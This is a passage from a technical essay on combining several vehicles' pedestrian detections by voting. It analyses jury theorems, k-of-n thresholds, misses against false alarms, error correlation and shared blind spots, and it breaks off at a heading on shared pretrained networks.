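Condorcet's formula, applied to the overall rate of 89.5%, gives a detection rate of 99.0% for a majority of five, but the true rate is 93.1%. The group detects more pedestrians overall than one car does, but it misses more of the distant ones, and a tester who looked only at the total would not notice. Adding cars stops helping after five, and a very large group would detect all the near pedestrians and none of the distant ones, for a total of 90%.

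So p has to exceed one half in each kind of scene, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls conditional competence. The encyclopedia also gives a weaker condition under which larger groups still do better but no longer approach perfection. For any given amount, p must be above one half by that amount at least as often as it is below one half by the same amount. The example would need at least as many scenes with a detection rate of 60% as with 40%, but it has none at 60%, so it fails the condition.

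A tester therefore has to decide which kinds of scene to examine separately. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) proposes evaluating pedestrian detection under conditions that include darkness, occlusion by vehicles, small or distant figures, motion blur, glare and dense crowds. Dividing scenes more finely makes independence within each kind more plausible, because the cars then face the same difficulty. It also makes the tester more likely to find a kind of scene in which the cars usually fail. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension between the theorem's two conditions.

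### How many reports to require

Condorcet's formula has only one error rate, but a perception stack has at least two, for misses and for false alarms. Suppose each of three cars misses 10% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 2% of empty scenes. Under a k-of-n rule, the ego vehicle accepts a pedestrian when at least k of the n cars report one. In work on sensor networks, such as *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), the rule with k = 1 is the OR rule and the rule with k = n is the AND rule. The probability that the group accepts is again a binomial sum:

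Q(k) = Σ C(n, j) × r^j × (1 − r)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

The sum gives the group's detection rate when r is each car's detection rate, 0.9, and the group's false-alarm rate when r is each car's false-alarm rate, 0.02.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One car alone | 10% | 2% |
| One of three | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Majority (two of three) | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| Unanimity (three of three) | 27.1% | under 0.001% |

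The one-of-three rule misses a pedestrian only if all three cars do, but it accepts any car's false alarm. Requiring all three cars to agree almost eliminates false alarms but nearly triples the misses. Only the majority rule reduces both errors here.

If the cars are equally reliable and their errors are independent, no way of combining their yes-or-no answers can beat the best k-of-n rule. As *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013) explains, the number of yes votes then contains everything the votes reveal about the right answer, so it doesn't matter which cars cast them.

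To choose k, a builder can work out the odds that a pedestrian is present for each possible number of cars reporting one. A car reports a pedestrian in 90% of scenes that have one and 2% of scenes that don't, so each report multiplies the odds by 45. A car reports nothing in 10% of scenes with a pedestrian and 98% of scenes without one, so each car that reports nothing divides the odds by 9.8. If a pedestrian is on the crossing in one scene out of 100, the odds start at 99 to 1 against.

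| Yes votes out of three | Odds of a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 93,000 to 1 against |
| 1 | 211 to 1 against |
| 2 | 2.1 to 1 in favour |
| 3 | 920 to 1 in favour |

The ego vehicle should brake for a single report only if a miss does more than 211 times as much harm as a false alarm. It should wait for all three only if a false alarm does more than 2.1 times as much harm as a miss. Between these limits, the majority rule is best. At a busy crossing with a pedestrian in every second scene, the first limit falls from 211 to 2.1, and a single report would usually be enough to brake. *Unified Analysis of Cooperative Spectrum Sensing over Composite and Generalized Fading Channels* (2015) applies the same approach to radio receivers that jointly detect a signal. It sets the number of receivers that must agree to minimize a weighted total of misses and false alarms, and in one example the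 best number is three. Requiring every receiver to agree gave the worst results.

This assumes that all n cars could see the crossing. Suppose one of three cars is behind a van, and the ego vehicle counts its missing report as a no. The majority rule then needs a report from both of the other cars, and misses rise from 2.8% to 19%, almost twice the rate of one car alone. *CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a system for detecting vehicles that send bad data, avoids this mistake when cars vote on whether to trust a sender. A car votes only if its own sensors can confirm or contradict the sender's report, and otherwise it abstains. A group that votes on objects also needs to leave out cars without a clear view, and n should count only the cars that remain.

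A yes-or-no vote also discards each car's confidence. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* cites several studies in which rules that combine graded values outperform votes but need more data and a better radio channel.

### When a majority is the wrong threshold

Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, find that the quorum in a group of animals or people, the share of yes votes needed to accept, should lie between the members' false-alarm rate and their detection rate. In a large group, the share of yes votes is close to the detection rate if there is something to detect and close to the false-alarm rate if there isn't. Any threshold between the two rates separates these cases. A majority threshold separates them only if the detection rate is above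 one half and the false-alarm rate is below it.

For the distant pedestrian, with a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, a quorum of one half is too high. With five cars, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Distant pedestrians detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One car alone | 40% | 2% |
| One of five | 92% | 9.6% |
| Two of five | 66% | 0.4% |
| Majority (three of five) | 32% | 0.01% |

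The two-of-five rule detects more pedestrians than one car and raises fewer false alarms. The one-of-five rule detects many more pedestrians but raises almost five times as many false alarms as one car. It does so even though a 10% quorum, which for five cars means one car, also lies between 2% and 40%. The condition guarantees an improvement in both rates only when the group is large enough. With only a few cars, a builder should calculate the exact rates for each k.

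Marshall and colleagues also simulate groups in which overall accuracy is misleading. Each member judges from a noisy signal whether something is present, such as a predator, and sets the threshold that would give the best decisions if it were alone. In one case, the predator is there 70% of the time and both errors are equally harmful. The parameters imply that each member detects 91% of the predators but also raises a false alarm in 64% of the cases without one, so it is right about 75% of the time. In a large group, the majority almost always reports a predator, because more than half the members usually do so even when there is none. The group's accuracy therefore falls to 70%, below that of a single member, although applying Condorcet's theorem to the members' overall accuracy would suggest that the majority is nearly always right. If the group instead reports a predator only when at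 least 75% of its members do, its accuracy approaches 100%.

In another case, where a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, Marshall and colleagues use a quorum of only 3.5%. Each member avoids false alarms by reporting only the clearest signals, so it detects just 17% of the predators. A few reports are then strong evidence, and a majority would almost never form. For cars with fixed error rates, however, the odds calculation gives a higher k when false alarms are worse. A builder who can adjust both k and the cars' detection thresholds therefore has to choose them together, because setting both high to prevent false alarms may make the group miss most pedestrians.

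### More than two classes

A planner must also distinguish between pedestrians, cyclists and signposts. With three possible classes, the right one can get the most votes without getting more than half. Suppose each car classifies a certain pedestrian correctly 45% of the time, as a cyclist 30% of the time and as a signpost 25% of the time. A rule that requires more than half of five votes picks the right class in 41% of cases. If the class with the most votes wins and ties are settled at random, three cars are right in 49% of cases and five cars in 53%.

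This is the plurality rule. List and Goodin (2001) showed that its success rate approaches 100% as the group grows, if voters are independent and equally reliable and each is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. *The More the Worst-Case-Merrier* (Karge and Rudolph, 2022) allows voters to differ in reliability and some to be malicious. Each voter can approve any number of classes, and the class with the most approvals wins. This voting method would suit ETSI's messages, because a car could approve every class that it lists above a set confidence.

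Karge and Rudolph replace the requirement that p exceed one half with a condition on the group's average. For each true class, the average probability of approving it must exceed the average probability of approving any other class by at least a fixed margin, Δp. The chance that the right class wins then approaches 100% as the group grows. As with distant pedestrians, the margin can be negative for people carrying boards even when it is large for pedestrians in general.

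The theorem still requires independent errors, and the correct class must be one of the options. If the only classes are pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle, voting cannot identify a deer.

Condorcet's guarantee that a larger group does better also no longer holds when voters differ in accuracy. If three of five cars are always right and two are always wrong, their average accuracy is 60% and their majority is always right. Seven cars that are each right 60% of the time have the same average accuracy, but their majority is right only 71% of the time. Karge and Rudolph prove that such reversals can occur at any group size. Adding weaker cars to a good one can also reduce accuracy. If two cars that are each right 60% of the time join one that is right 90% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time. Giving the better car more weight can prevent this loss.

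Karge and Rudolph also calculate how many voters are enough to guarantee a success rate P with m classes. One of their two bounds is

n ≥ (2/Δp²) × ln[2(m − 1)/(1 − P)]

With 11 classes and a margin of 0.5, about 42 voters are enough for a success rate of 90%. With four classes and a margin of 0.8, 13 are enough, but that is more cars than will usually have a clear view of one crossing. The bound is very cautious because it has to cover every mix of voters with the same margin. With two classes, a single car that is right 90% of the time has a margin of 0.8, yet the bound requires ten cars with that margin to reach 90%. For a small group, a builder will learn more by measuring how often each car confuses one class with another and calculating the vote's success rate directly.

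## How much correlation removes the gain

If three cars each miss 10% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses only 2.8%. Cars that run similar software or face the same low sun tend to miss the same pedestrians, so the vote corrects fewer errors. How much of the gain is lost depends on the error correlation ρ and, with three or more cars, on how often all of them fail together, which ρ does not measure.

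### Two vehicles

Suppose two vehicles have the same error rate e. They both err with probability e² if their errors are independent, and with probability e if their errors are identical. The correlation ρ says how far along the way from e² to e the true figure lies:

P(both err) = e² + ρe(1 − e)

With e = 10% and ρ = 0.5, this gives a joint miss rate of 5.5%, which matches the 55 scenes in 1,000 in which cars A and B both missed the pedestrian. If the errors were independent, the rate would be e², or 1%. The actual rate is higher by a factor of 1 + ρ(1 − e)/e, which is 5.5 here. For a fixed positive ρ, this factor grows as the vehicles' error rate e falls.

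| Error rate of each vehicle | Both err if independent | Both err if ρ = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.09% | 1.09 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1 million | 11 in 1 million | 11 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 million | 101 in 100 million | 101 |

A correlation of 0.01 between two vehicles' errors hardly matters if both vehicles err fairly often, but if both err very rarely, it makes joint failures many times more frequent than they would be if the errors were independent. If each vehicle errs with probability e and their errors have correlation ρ, the second vehicle errs with probability e + ρ(1 − e) when the first does. This probability stays above ρ however small e becomes. Once e is well below ρ, cutting both vehicles' error rates tenfold makes joint failures only about ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times if the errors were independent.

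Whether a small correlation spoils the gain depends on the claim being made. Suppose each car misses 0.1% of pedestrians and the ego vehicle accepts any report. If the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.01, the second car still prevents 98.9% of the ego vehicle's misses, compared with 99.9% under independence. This supports a claim that the pair removes nearly all misses, but not a claim that it misses only one pedestrian in a million, since it misses one in 91,000.

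When the error rates differ, e(1 − e) becomes √[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) uses this general form for jurors. With unequal error rates, ρ can't reach 1. If one car misses 2% of pedestrians and the other misses 10%, ρ is at most 0.43. At that value, the weaker car misses every pedestrian the better car misses, so it can't correct any of those misses, even though 0.43 looks like a moderate correlation.

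### Vehicles that follow a shared signal

For three or more cars, we need a model of how their errors are correlated. Boland, Proschan and Tong proposed one for juries in 1989, in which an opinion leader influences the jurors. For vehicles, we replace the leader with a signal that represents whatever the cars have in common. In each scene, each car copies the signal with probability π and otherwise makes its own judgement, which is independent of the signal and of the other cars' own judgements.

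If the signal is as reliable as the cars, each car still errs with probability e. Two cars both copy the signal with probability π², and then they both err whenever the signal is wrong, with probability e. In all other cases at least one of them judges alone, so both err with probability e². Together this gives

P(both err) = π²e + (1 − π²)e² = e² + π²e(1 − e)

Comparing this with the formula for two vehicles gives ρ = π². Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, reaches the same result from the covariance of the votes. Cars can therefore follow the signal fairly often even when ρ is small. Each car follows it in a tenth of all scenes when ρ is 0.01, and in half of them when ρ is 0.25.

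If three cars have 10% error each and ρ = 0.25, then π is 0.5. In the 10% of scenes where the signal is wrong, each car is wrong with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%, and the majority is wrong with probability 57.5%. In the other 90%, each car is wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, and the majority with probability 0.7%. Overall, the majority is wrong in 0.1 × 57.5% + 0.9 × 0.7% = 6.4% of scenes.

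Five cars do slightly better, at 6.0%. After that, adding cars does harm:

| Vehicles | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| 101 | near 0 | 0.1% | 8.4% |
| Without limit | 0 | 0 | 10% |

In the last column, a bigger group removes the few errors that occur when the signal is right. But when the signal is wrong, each car is more likely to be wrong than right, so a bigger group is more likely to follow the signal. As the group grows, its error rate approaches 10%, the share of scenes in which the signal is wrong, so all the cars together are no better than one. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, cites a related result by Dietrich and List that if all voters rely on the same few sources, even a very large electorate can't be more reliable than those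 sources.

For a majority of three, the model gives a simple answer to how much of the gain is left. Independent cars reduce the error rate by e(1 − e)(1 − 2e), which is 7.2 percentage points at 10% error. With correlated cars, this reduction shrinks by the factor

1 − 3ρ + 2ρ√ρ

The share of the gain that remains doesn't depend on the error rate. It is 97% at a correlation of ρ = 0.01, 76% at 0.1, 50% at 0.25 and 21% at 0.5. In this model, the gain disappears completely only when the errors are identical.

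### The threshold for large groups

The last two columns of the table end at opposite extremes because a large group's error rate depends on whether each car is more likely to be wrong than right when the signal is wrong. Each car then errs with probability π + (1 − π)e. If that is below one half, most cars in a large group are still right, and the group's error rate approaches zero as cars are added. If it is above one half, the group's error rate approaches the signal's own.

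Karge states the condition in terms of Δp, the margin by which a car is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one:

ρ < [Δp / (Δp + 1)]²

For a car that is right 90% of the time, Δp is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the threshold is (0.8/1.8)², or about 0.20. With two possible answers, this is also the point at which a car following a wrong signal errs half the time.

| Each vehicle right | Threshold for ρ |
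|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.24 |

The gain disappears at a correlation below 0.25, however reliable the cars are. With less reliable cars it disappears at a much lower correlation, because less influence from a wrong signal is enough to make most of them wrong.

Karge's condition builds on a theorem by Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, which allows more than two answers and cars of different reliability. The version with ρ also gives a guaranteed success rate for n cars and m classes:

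P ≥ 1 − (m − 1) × [p × exp(−½nΔp²(1 − √ρ)²) + (1 − p) × exp(−½n(Δp(1 − √ρ) − √ρ)²)]

The first exponential covers scenes in which the signal is right, and the second covers those in which it is wrong. At the threshold the second exponent is zero, so adding cars no longer reduces that term. Like the bound for independent voters, this bound is too loose for a few cars at a crossing. With two classes, 90% reliability and ρ = 0.1, the bound requires 33 cars to guarantee a success rate of 95%, while the model gives 95.5% for three cars.

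The threshold of ρ = 0.20 also doesn't mark a sudden change for a group of three cars. They already lose some of the gain at lower correlations, and they still beat one car when the correlation is above 0.20.

All this assumes a signal exactly as reliable as the cars. If the signal is right with probability q and each car's own judgement with probability p, then a car's final answer is right with probability μ = πq + (1 − π)p. Karge shows that the correlation becomes

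ρ = π²q(1 − q) / [μ(1 − μ)]

Suppose the signal is right 99% of the time and the cars copy it in half of all scenes. Each car's error rate falls from 10% to 5.5%, and ρ is only 0.05. A majority of three cars is wrong in 1.3% of scenes, compared with 2.8% if the cars ignore the signal. With seven cars, copying the signal raises the majority's error rate from 0.3% to 0.6%, because the signal's own errors now limit the group. A builder who removes a shared but accurate input to lower ρ may therefore make a small group worse. Pivato credits Estlund with an early proof that opinion leaders can make a majority more reliable.

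Karge finds that when cars differ in reliability, the covariance is still π²q(1 − q) for every pair, but ρ varies from pair to pair. A single value of ρ therefore cannot describe a mixed group.

### Misses and false alarms under other rules

Under some k-of-n rules, correlation raises one kind of error and lowers the other. The table again uses three cars that each miss 10% of pedestrians and raise a false alarm in 2% of empty scenes. It applies the shared-signal model with ρ = 0.25 both to scenes with a pedestrian and to empty scenes.

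| Rule | Misses: independent | Misses: ρ = 0.25 | False alarms: independent | False alarms: ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.1% | 1.7% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 6.4% | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| Unanimity | 27.1% | 21.9% | under 0.001% | 0.27% |

Under the one-of-three rule, correlation raises misses seventeenfold but lowers false alarms, because false alarms on the same scene count only once. Under the unanimity rule, it lowers misses and raises false alarms. Under the majority rule, it raises both. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves the majority result for small correlations, provided each member detects more than half of what is there and raises false alarms in less than half of the cases where nothing is there.

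Distant pedestrians don't meet that condition, because each car detects them only 40% of the time. A majority vote among three independent cars detects 35.2% of them, and with ρ = 0.25 the figure rises to 37.6%. Correlation makes a group behave more like a single car, which improves the result wherever the vote does worse than one car.

### A shared blind spot

A shared blind spot, such as people carrying boards, makes every car fail, whereas in the shared-signal model each car still has some chance of judging correctly when the signal is wrong. Suppose the blind spot occurs in 3% of scenes and the cars err independently in the rest. For each car to have a 10% error rate overall, it must err in about 7.2% of the remaining scenes, since 3% + 97% × 7.2% ≈ 10%.

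Two cars then both err in 3% + 97% × (7.2%)² = 3.5% of scenes. Solving the formula for two vehicles gives ρ = 0.28. In general, if the blind spot covers a share s of all scenes,

ρ = s(1 − e) / [e(1 − s)]

A majority vote of three cars is wrong in the 3% of scenes in the blind spot and in 1.5% of the other scenes, or 4.4% overall. Adding cars removes errors outside the blind spot but not those inside it, so no group's error rate falls below 3%. The next table compares this case with one where the cars follow a shared signal, at the same error rate and ρ.

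| Vehicles | Shared signal, ρ = 0.28 | Shared blind spot, ρ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| Without limit | 10% | 3% |

A tester who examined the cars in pairs could not distinguish the two groups. But as more cars join the vote, one group's small gain from voting disappears, while the other group keeps a large gain.

A blind spot can also be the worse case. At ρ = 0.1, below Karge's threshold of 0.20, a large group can approach certainty if the correlation comes from a shared signal. A blind spot with the same ρ covers 1.1% of scenes, and adding cars can't bring the error rate below that. So a measured ρ below the threshold guarantees that a large group will be nearly always right only if Karge's model also fits the cars.

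The difference is even larger for very reliable cars under the one-of-n rule. Suppose each of three cars misses 0.1% of pedestrians and ρ is 0.01. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same pedestrian once in a billion cases. With a shared signal, this happens about once in a million cases, the same rate as for two independent cars. With a blind spot, it happens about once in 100,000 cases, and adding a fourth or fifth car doesn't lower that rate.

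In both models, each scene has a difficulty, meaning the probability that any one car errs in it, and the cars err independently once we know the difficulty. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) recounts that Ladha used a theorem by de Finetti to describe interchangeable voters in this way. The correlation ρ is the variance of the difficulty across scenes divided by e(1 − e). The error of a very large group depends instead on the share of scenes with a difficulty above one half, which is 10% with the shared signal and 3% with the blind spot.

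The cars erred independently among the near pedestrians and among the distant ones, but their misses have a correlation of 0.29 over all 1,000 pedestrians because every car was more likely to miss the distant ones. The value of ρ therefore depends on the mix of scenes and means little if reported without it.

### Why the pairwise correlation is not enough

For three equally reliable cars, we can write the error of the majority exactly. Let q be the probability that two particular cars both err and t the probability that all three do. Adding up the three pairs counts each triple failure three times instead of once, so

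P(majority errs) = 3q − 2t

The error rate and ρ determine q but not t. At a given q, more triple failures mean fewer majority errors, because a scene where all three vehicles err accounts for three pairs of errors but only one majority error.

In the best case, two cars never fail together without the third, so t = q and the majority errs with probability q. In the worst case, all three never fail together, and the majority errs with probability 3q. For cars with 10% error this gives the following range:

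| ρ | Lowest possible | Shared blind spot | Shared signal | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% | 8.4% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.8% | 13.8% |

Even ρ = 0 doesn't determine how often the majority errs, because three cars can be independent in pairs without being independent as a group. At ρ = 0.2, the majority may still err in only 2.8% of scenes, the same as if the cars were independent. Above a ρ of about 0.26, it may do worse than one car.

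Kaniovski uses linear programming, which finds the highest and lowest values that a set of constraints allows, to compute limits on how often a jury's majority is right. If three jurors are each right 75% of the time and their votes have a correlation of 0.2, the majority may be right anywhere between 70% and 90% of the time, so it can be less or more accurate than one juror alone.

Calculating a single figure requires the missing information. Bahadur's 1961 representation supplies it through higher-order correlations, which describe how sets of three or more voters err together. Three voters have four correlations in all, five have 26 and seven have 120. Estimating them would take far more data than a tester is likely to have, so Kaniovski examines two ways of choosing a distribution from the pairwise correlations alone.

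The first assumption sets all higher-order correlations to zero. A majority of three then keeps a fraction 1 − 3ρ of the gain it would have if errors were independent, so the gain disappears at ρ = 1/3 and becomes a loss above that. Adding cars can also lower accuracy. If each car is right 60% of the time and ρ is 0.2, Kaniovski's formula gives 61.9% for three cars, 61.3% for five and 59.4% for seven. He finds that adding cars helps again beyond a certain group size, but he also shows that large groups can satisfy this assumption only if the correlation is very small.

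The second choice takes the distribution with the required correlation that is closest to independence by least squares. With this distribution, the correlation does not change the accuracy of a majority vote among equally reliable voters. Kaniovski (2008), in *An Invariance Result for Homogeneous Juries with Correlated Votes*, shows that such distributions exist for juries of any size. Under them, the correlation still affects accuracy if the voters differ in reliability or the rule requires more than a simple majority.

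Neither choice describes real cars, and Kaniovski doesn't claim that either does. Setting the triple correlation to zero is a strong assumption, and it is probably wrong for a group with a common cause of failure. The blind spot has a large triple correlation because it makes all the cars fail at once. With three cars, a tester can count triple failures directly and put the result into 3q − 2t. Under the one-of-three rule, the group misses only when all three cars fail, so pairwise figures give only an upper limit on its misses.

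### Errors that fall on different cases

Correlation can also be negative, meaning the cars make errors together less often than they would if their errors were independent. This might happen when two cars face each other at sunset, since only one has the sun in its camera. Suppose three cars each miss 10% of pedestrians, but no two ever miss the same one. In 1,000 scenes with one pedestrian each, exactly one car is wrong in 300 scenes and none is wrong in the other 700. A majority vote is therefore never wrong, although the correlation between any two cars' errors is only −0.11.

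*More, better or different* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) gives an even more striking case, in which a bare majority of the voters is right every time and all such majorities are equally likely. With three cars, this means that exactly one is wrong in each scene. Each car then errs in a third of scenes and ρ is −0.5, yet the majority is always right. If three cars had the same error rate but erred independently, the majority would be wrong in 26% of scenes.

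Pivato concludes that negative correlation between errors never hurts a large group, however strong it is, but builders have less room to use it than this suggests. The probability that two cars fail together can't be below zero, so for cars with error rate e, ρ can't fall below −e/(1 − e). This limit is −0.11 for cars with 10% error and −0.001 for cars with 0.1%. Accurate cars that err independently already fail together so rarely that negative correlation can add little. Kaniovski also points out that three cars can't all be perfectly negatively correlated with one another, because with two possible answers the third car has to agree with one of the others.

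Under the one-of-n rule, negative correlation between the cars' errors reduces misses but increases false alarms. The ego vehicle receives reports of a pedestrian who isn't there in the most scenes when no two cars raise a false alarm in the same scene.

### Guarantees that don't need a model

A builder may not know why the cars err together. Ladha's jury theorem of 1992, in the form that Arrhenius and Markström give, needs only the average reliability and the pairwise correlations. If p is the average probability of being right, let d = n(p − ½), the expected number of correct votes beyond half. Let σ² be the variance of the number of correct votes. Then

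P(majority right) ≥ d² / (σ² + d²)

If n cars each have error rate e, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, the number of wrong votes has variance σ² = ne(1 − e)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Positive correlation increases this variance and weakens the guarantee, while negative correlation reduces the variance and strengthens the guarantee.

For three cars with 10% error and ρ = 0.25, d = 1.2 and σ² = 0.405, so Ladha's theorem guarantees that the majority is right at least 78% of the time. One car alone is right 90% of the time, so this guarantee doesn't show that the group does better. The exact lower limit from 3q is much higher, at 90.25%. For a very large group with the same ρ, Ladha's guarantee rises to 88%, close to the 90% of the shared-signal model. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what happens to large electorates than for approving a group of three cars. Arrhenius and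 Markström say that the bound performs badly in their example of bare majorities, but the number of correct votes never varies in that example, so σ² is zero and the guarantee is 100%.

The formula for σ² is also the basis for a common shortcut, which divides n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ to get an "effective number" of independent voters. At ρ = 0.25, five cars count as 2.5 and an unlimited number as four. This is correct for the variance of the votes, but it predicts the error of a majority poorly. Three independent cars err in 2.8% of scenes, while a very large group with an effective number of four may err in 10%.

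Pivato proves that, as a group grows, it approaches certainty of being right if the average covariance between its members' errors tends towards zero and each member is on average inclined towards the right answer. The result applies to majority voting, the plurality rule and averages of numerical estimates. The covariance condition is sufficient but not necessary, because cars that follow a shared signal with ρ = 0.1 keep a constant covariance and still approach certainty.

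Whether the average covariance between errors tends towards zero as the group grows depends on which vehicles join. Pivato considers social networks in which people's errors correlate only with those of their neighbours. The average covariance vanishes if the typical number of neighbours grows more slowly than the group, as it would if each newcomer had only a few. For vehicles, the closest equivalent of a neighbour may be a car with the same software. If four manufacturers each supply a quarter of the cars, the number of such neighbours grows in proportion to the group. If errors have a correlation of 0.4 between cars of the same make and none between makes, the average correlation tends towards 0.1 rather than zero. The limit would be 0.2 with two equal manufacturers and 0.4 with one.

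## Why vehicles make the same mistakes, and how to make them less alike

The example of four manufacturers assumed that cars of different makes err independently. This is unlikely even if the makers share no code, data or parts, because their cars encounter the same scenes, and some scenes are hard for any perception system. Anything else that two cars have in common, from training images to maps, can make their errors more correlated.

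### Scenes that are hard for every stack

Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for ordinary software in 1985. Engineers at the time hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, an input's difficulty θ is the probability that a version fails on it if we pick the version at random from all those that teams might have written. Two versions fail independently once we know the difficulty, as cars do in the shared-signal and blind-spot models. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

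P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate expected under independence. The variance can't be negative, so two separately built versions can at best match that rate, and only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose each stack has a 1% risk of error in 90% of encounters and an 11% risk in the other 10%, perhaps those with pedestrians in the rain at night. Each stack then errs in 2% of encounters. If errors were independent across all encounters, two stacks would both err in 0.04% of them. If errors are independent only within each group, both stacks err in 0.9 × (1%)² + 0.1 × (11%)² = 0.13% of encounters, or 3.25 times as often. Three stacks all err about 17 times as often as full independence predicts. The correlation between any two stacks' errors is 0.046, which a tester could easily dismiss as small.

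The hard encounters cause 55% of each stack's errors but 93% of the joint errors, so effort is best spent there. If both makers eliminated every error in the easy encounters, each stack's error rate would fall by 45%, but joint errors would fall by only 7%. If they instead halved their error rates in the hard encounters, each stack's overall error rate would fall by 28% and joint errors by 70%.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the two difficulties, which can be zero or negative. Suppose low sun and fog each make up a tenth of encounters. One stack has an 11% risk of error in low sun, the other has an 11% risk in fog, and each has a 1% risk everywhere else. The two stacks then err together in 0.03% of encounters,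 compared with 0.13% if they had the same hard cases. A builder gains most from combining stacks with different hard cases, but separate development alone doesn't guarantee that difference.

In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, and in the worst cases eight did. This was far more than would be expected if failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected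 the assumption at the 99% confidence level.

The students worked separately, but they shared a specification and a problem with some tricky cases. Makers of perception stacks similarly all have to detect the same small, dark or half-hidden pedestrians, and many use similar lists of object classes. Voting can still help, because versions that sometimes fail together can correct many of each other's errors. The experiment also doesn't give a value of ρ for neural networks, which fail for different reasons than handwritten programs do.

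### Shared training data and labels

A network tends to fail on scenes that were rare in its training data, so two networks trained on the same data may fail on the same scenes even if their designs differ. Shared labels can also cause shared errors. If the people who annotated the recordings marked wheelchair users as "other object", every network trained on those labels will tend to do the same. A test labelled by the same annotators will count that answer as correct and so miss the error.

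Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured the effect of shared data in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* They trained pairs of small neural networks to classify handwritten letters and, separately, tiny colour photographs of animals and machines. The two networks in a pair trained either on the same images or on non-overlapping halves of the dataset. Some pairs also differed in architecture or in how their starting weights were set. Each result is an average over ten runs.

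The table compares pairs that shared all three with pairs that shared none. The last column follows from the formula for two vehicles.

| Pair of networks | Error correlation | Each wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, everything shared | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Letters, nothing shared | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% |
| Photographs, everything shared | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22.3% |
| Photographs, nothing shared | 0.65 | 33.7% | 25.9% |

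Nearly all of the drop in correlation came from training the networks on separate images. Changing only the architecture or the starting weights left the correlation for letters at 0.71. But the networks trained on separate images were also less accurate, which cancelled the benefit. With letters, the two networks were wrong together just as often whether or not they shared anything, and with photographs the separate networks were wrong together more often.

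The loss of accuracy is puzzling, because Gottschalk and colleagues report that they gave every network half of the training images to keep the comparison fair. The two kinds of pair may therefore have differed in more than how much their data overlapped. The "separate" images also came from the same labelled collection, and the "different" architecture only added a layer to the same simple network. Two carmakers that record and label their own data in different cities would probably differ more. On the other hand, their networks have to find objects in full traffic scenes, which is much harder than naming a letter. The correlation of 0.58 is evidence that separate training isn't enough to make networks' errors independent, but it shouldn't be used as an estimate for two cars.

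Gottschalk and colleagues also checked whether difficulty could explain the correlation. They sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were, using uncertainty as a stand-in for difficulty. If difficulty fully explained the correlation and uncertainty measured difficulty perfectly, the correlation within each group would be close to zero. Among the most uncertain images, it was 0.27 for letters and 0.23 for photographs, even for networks that shared nothing. Among the images on which both networks were most confident, it was close to 1, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too.

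Those confident answers probably included few errors, and some of these may have been errors in the labels. If two separately trained networks both confidently read a letter as an "l" and the label is "i", the label may be wrong. A tester should check such cases by hand before counting them as joint failures. Wrong labels can raise or lower a measured correlation, because they create apparent joint errors when both networks are right and hide errors that networks have learned from the same annotators.

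Giving each stack its own data and annotators can make their mistakes less alike, but it leaves each stack with less to learn from. For rare scenes, pooling data may work better. If two makers pooled their recordings of people carrying boards, their stacks' training would be more alike, but both stacks could still miss the same person less often. In the example, halving the risk in the hard encounters similarly removed 70% of the joint errors. A builder should therefore judge a change in training data by the number of joint errors, not just by ρ.

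### Shared pretrained networks and suppliers

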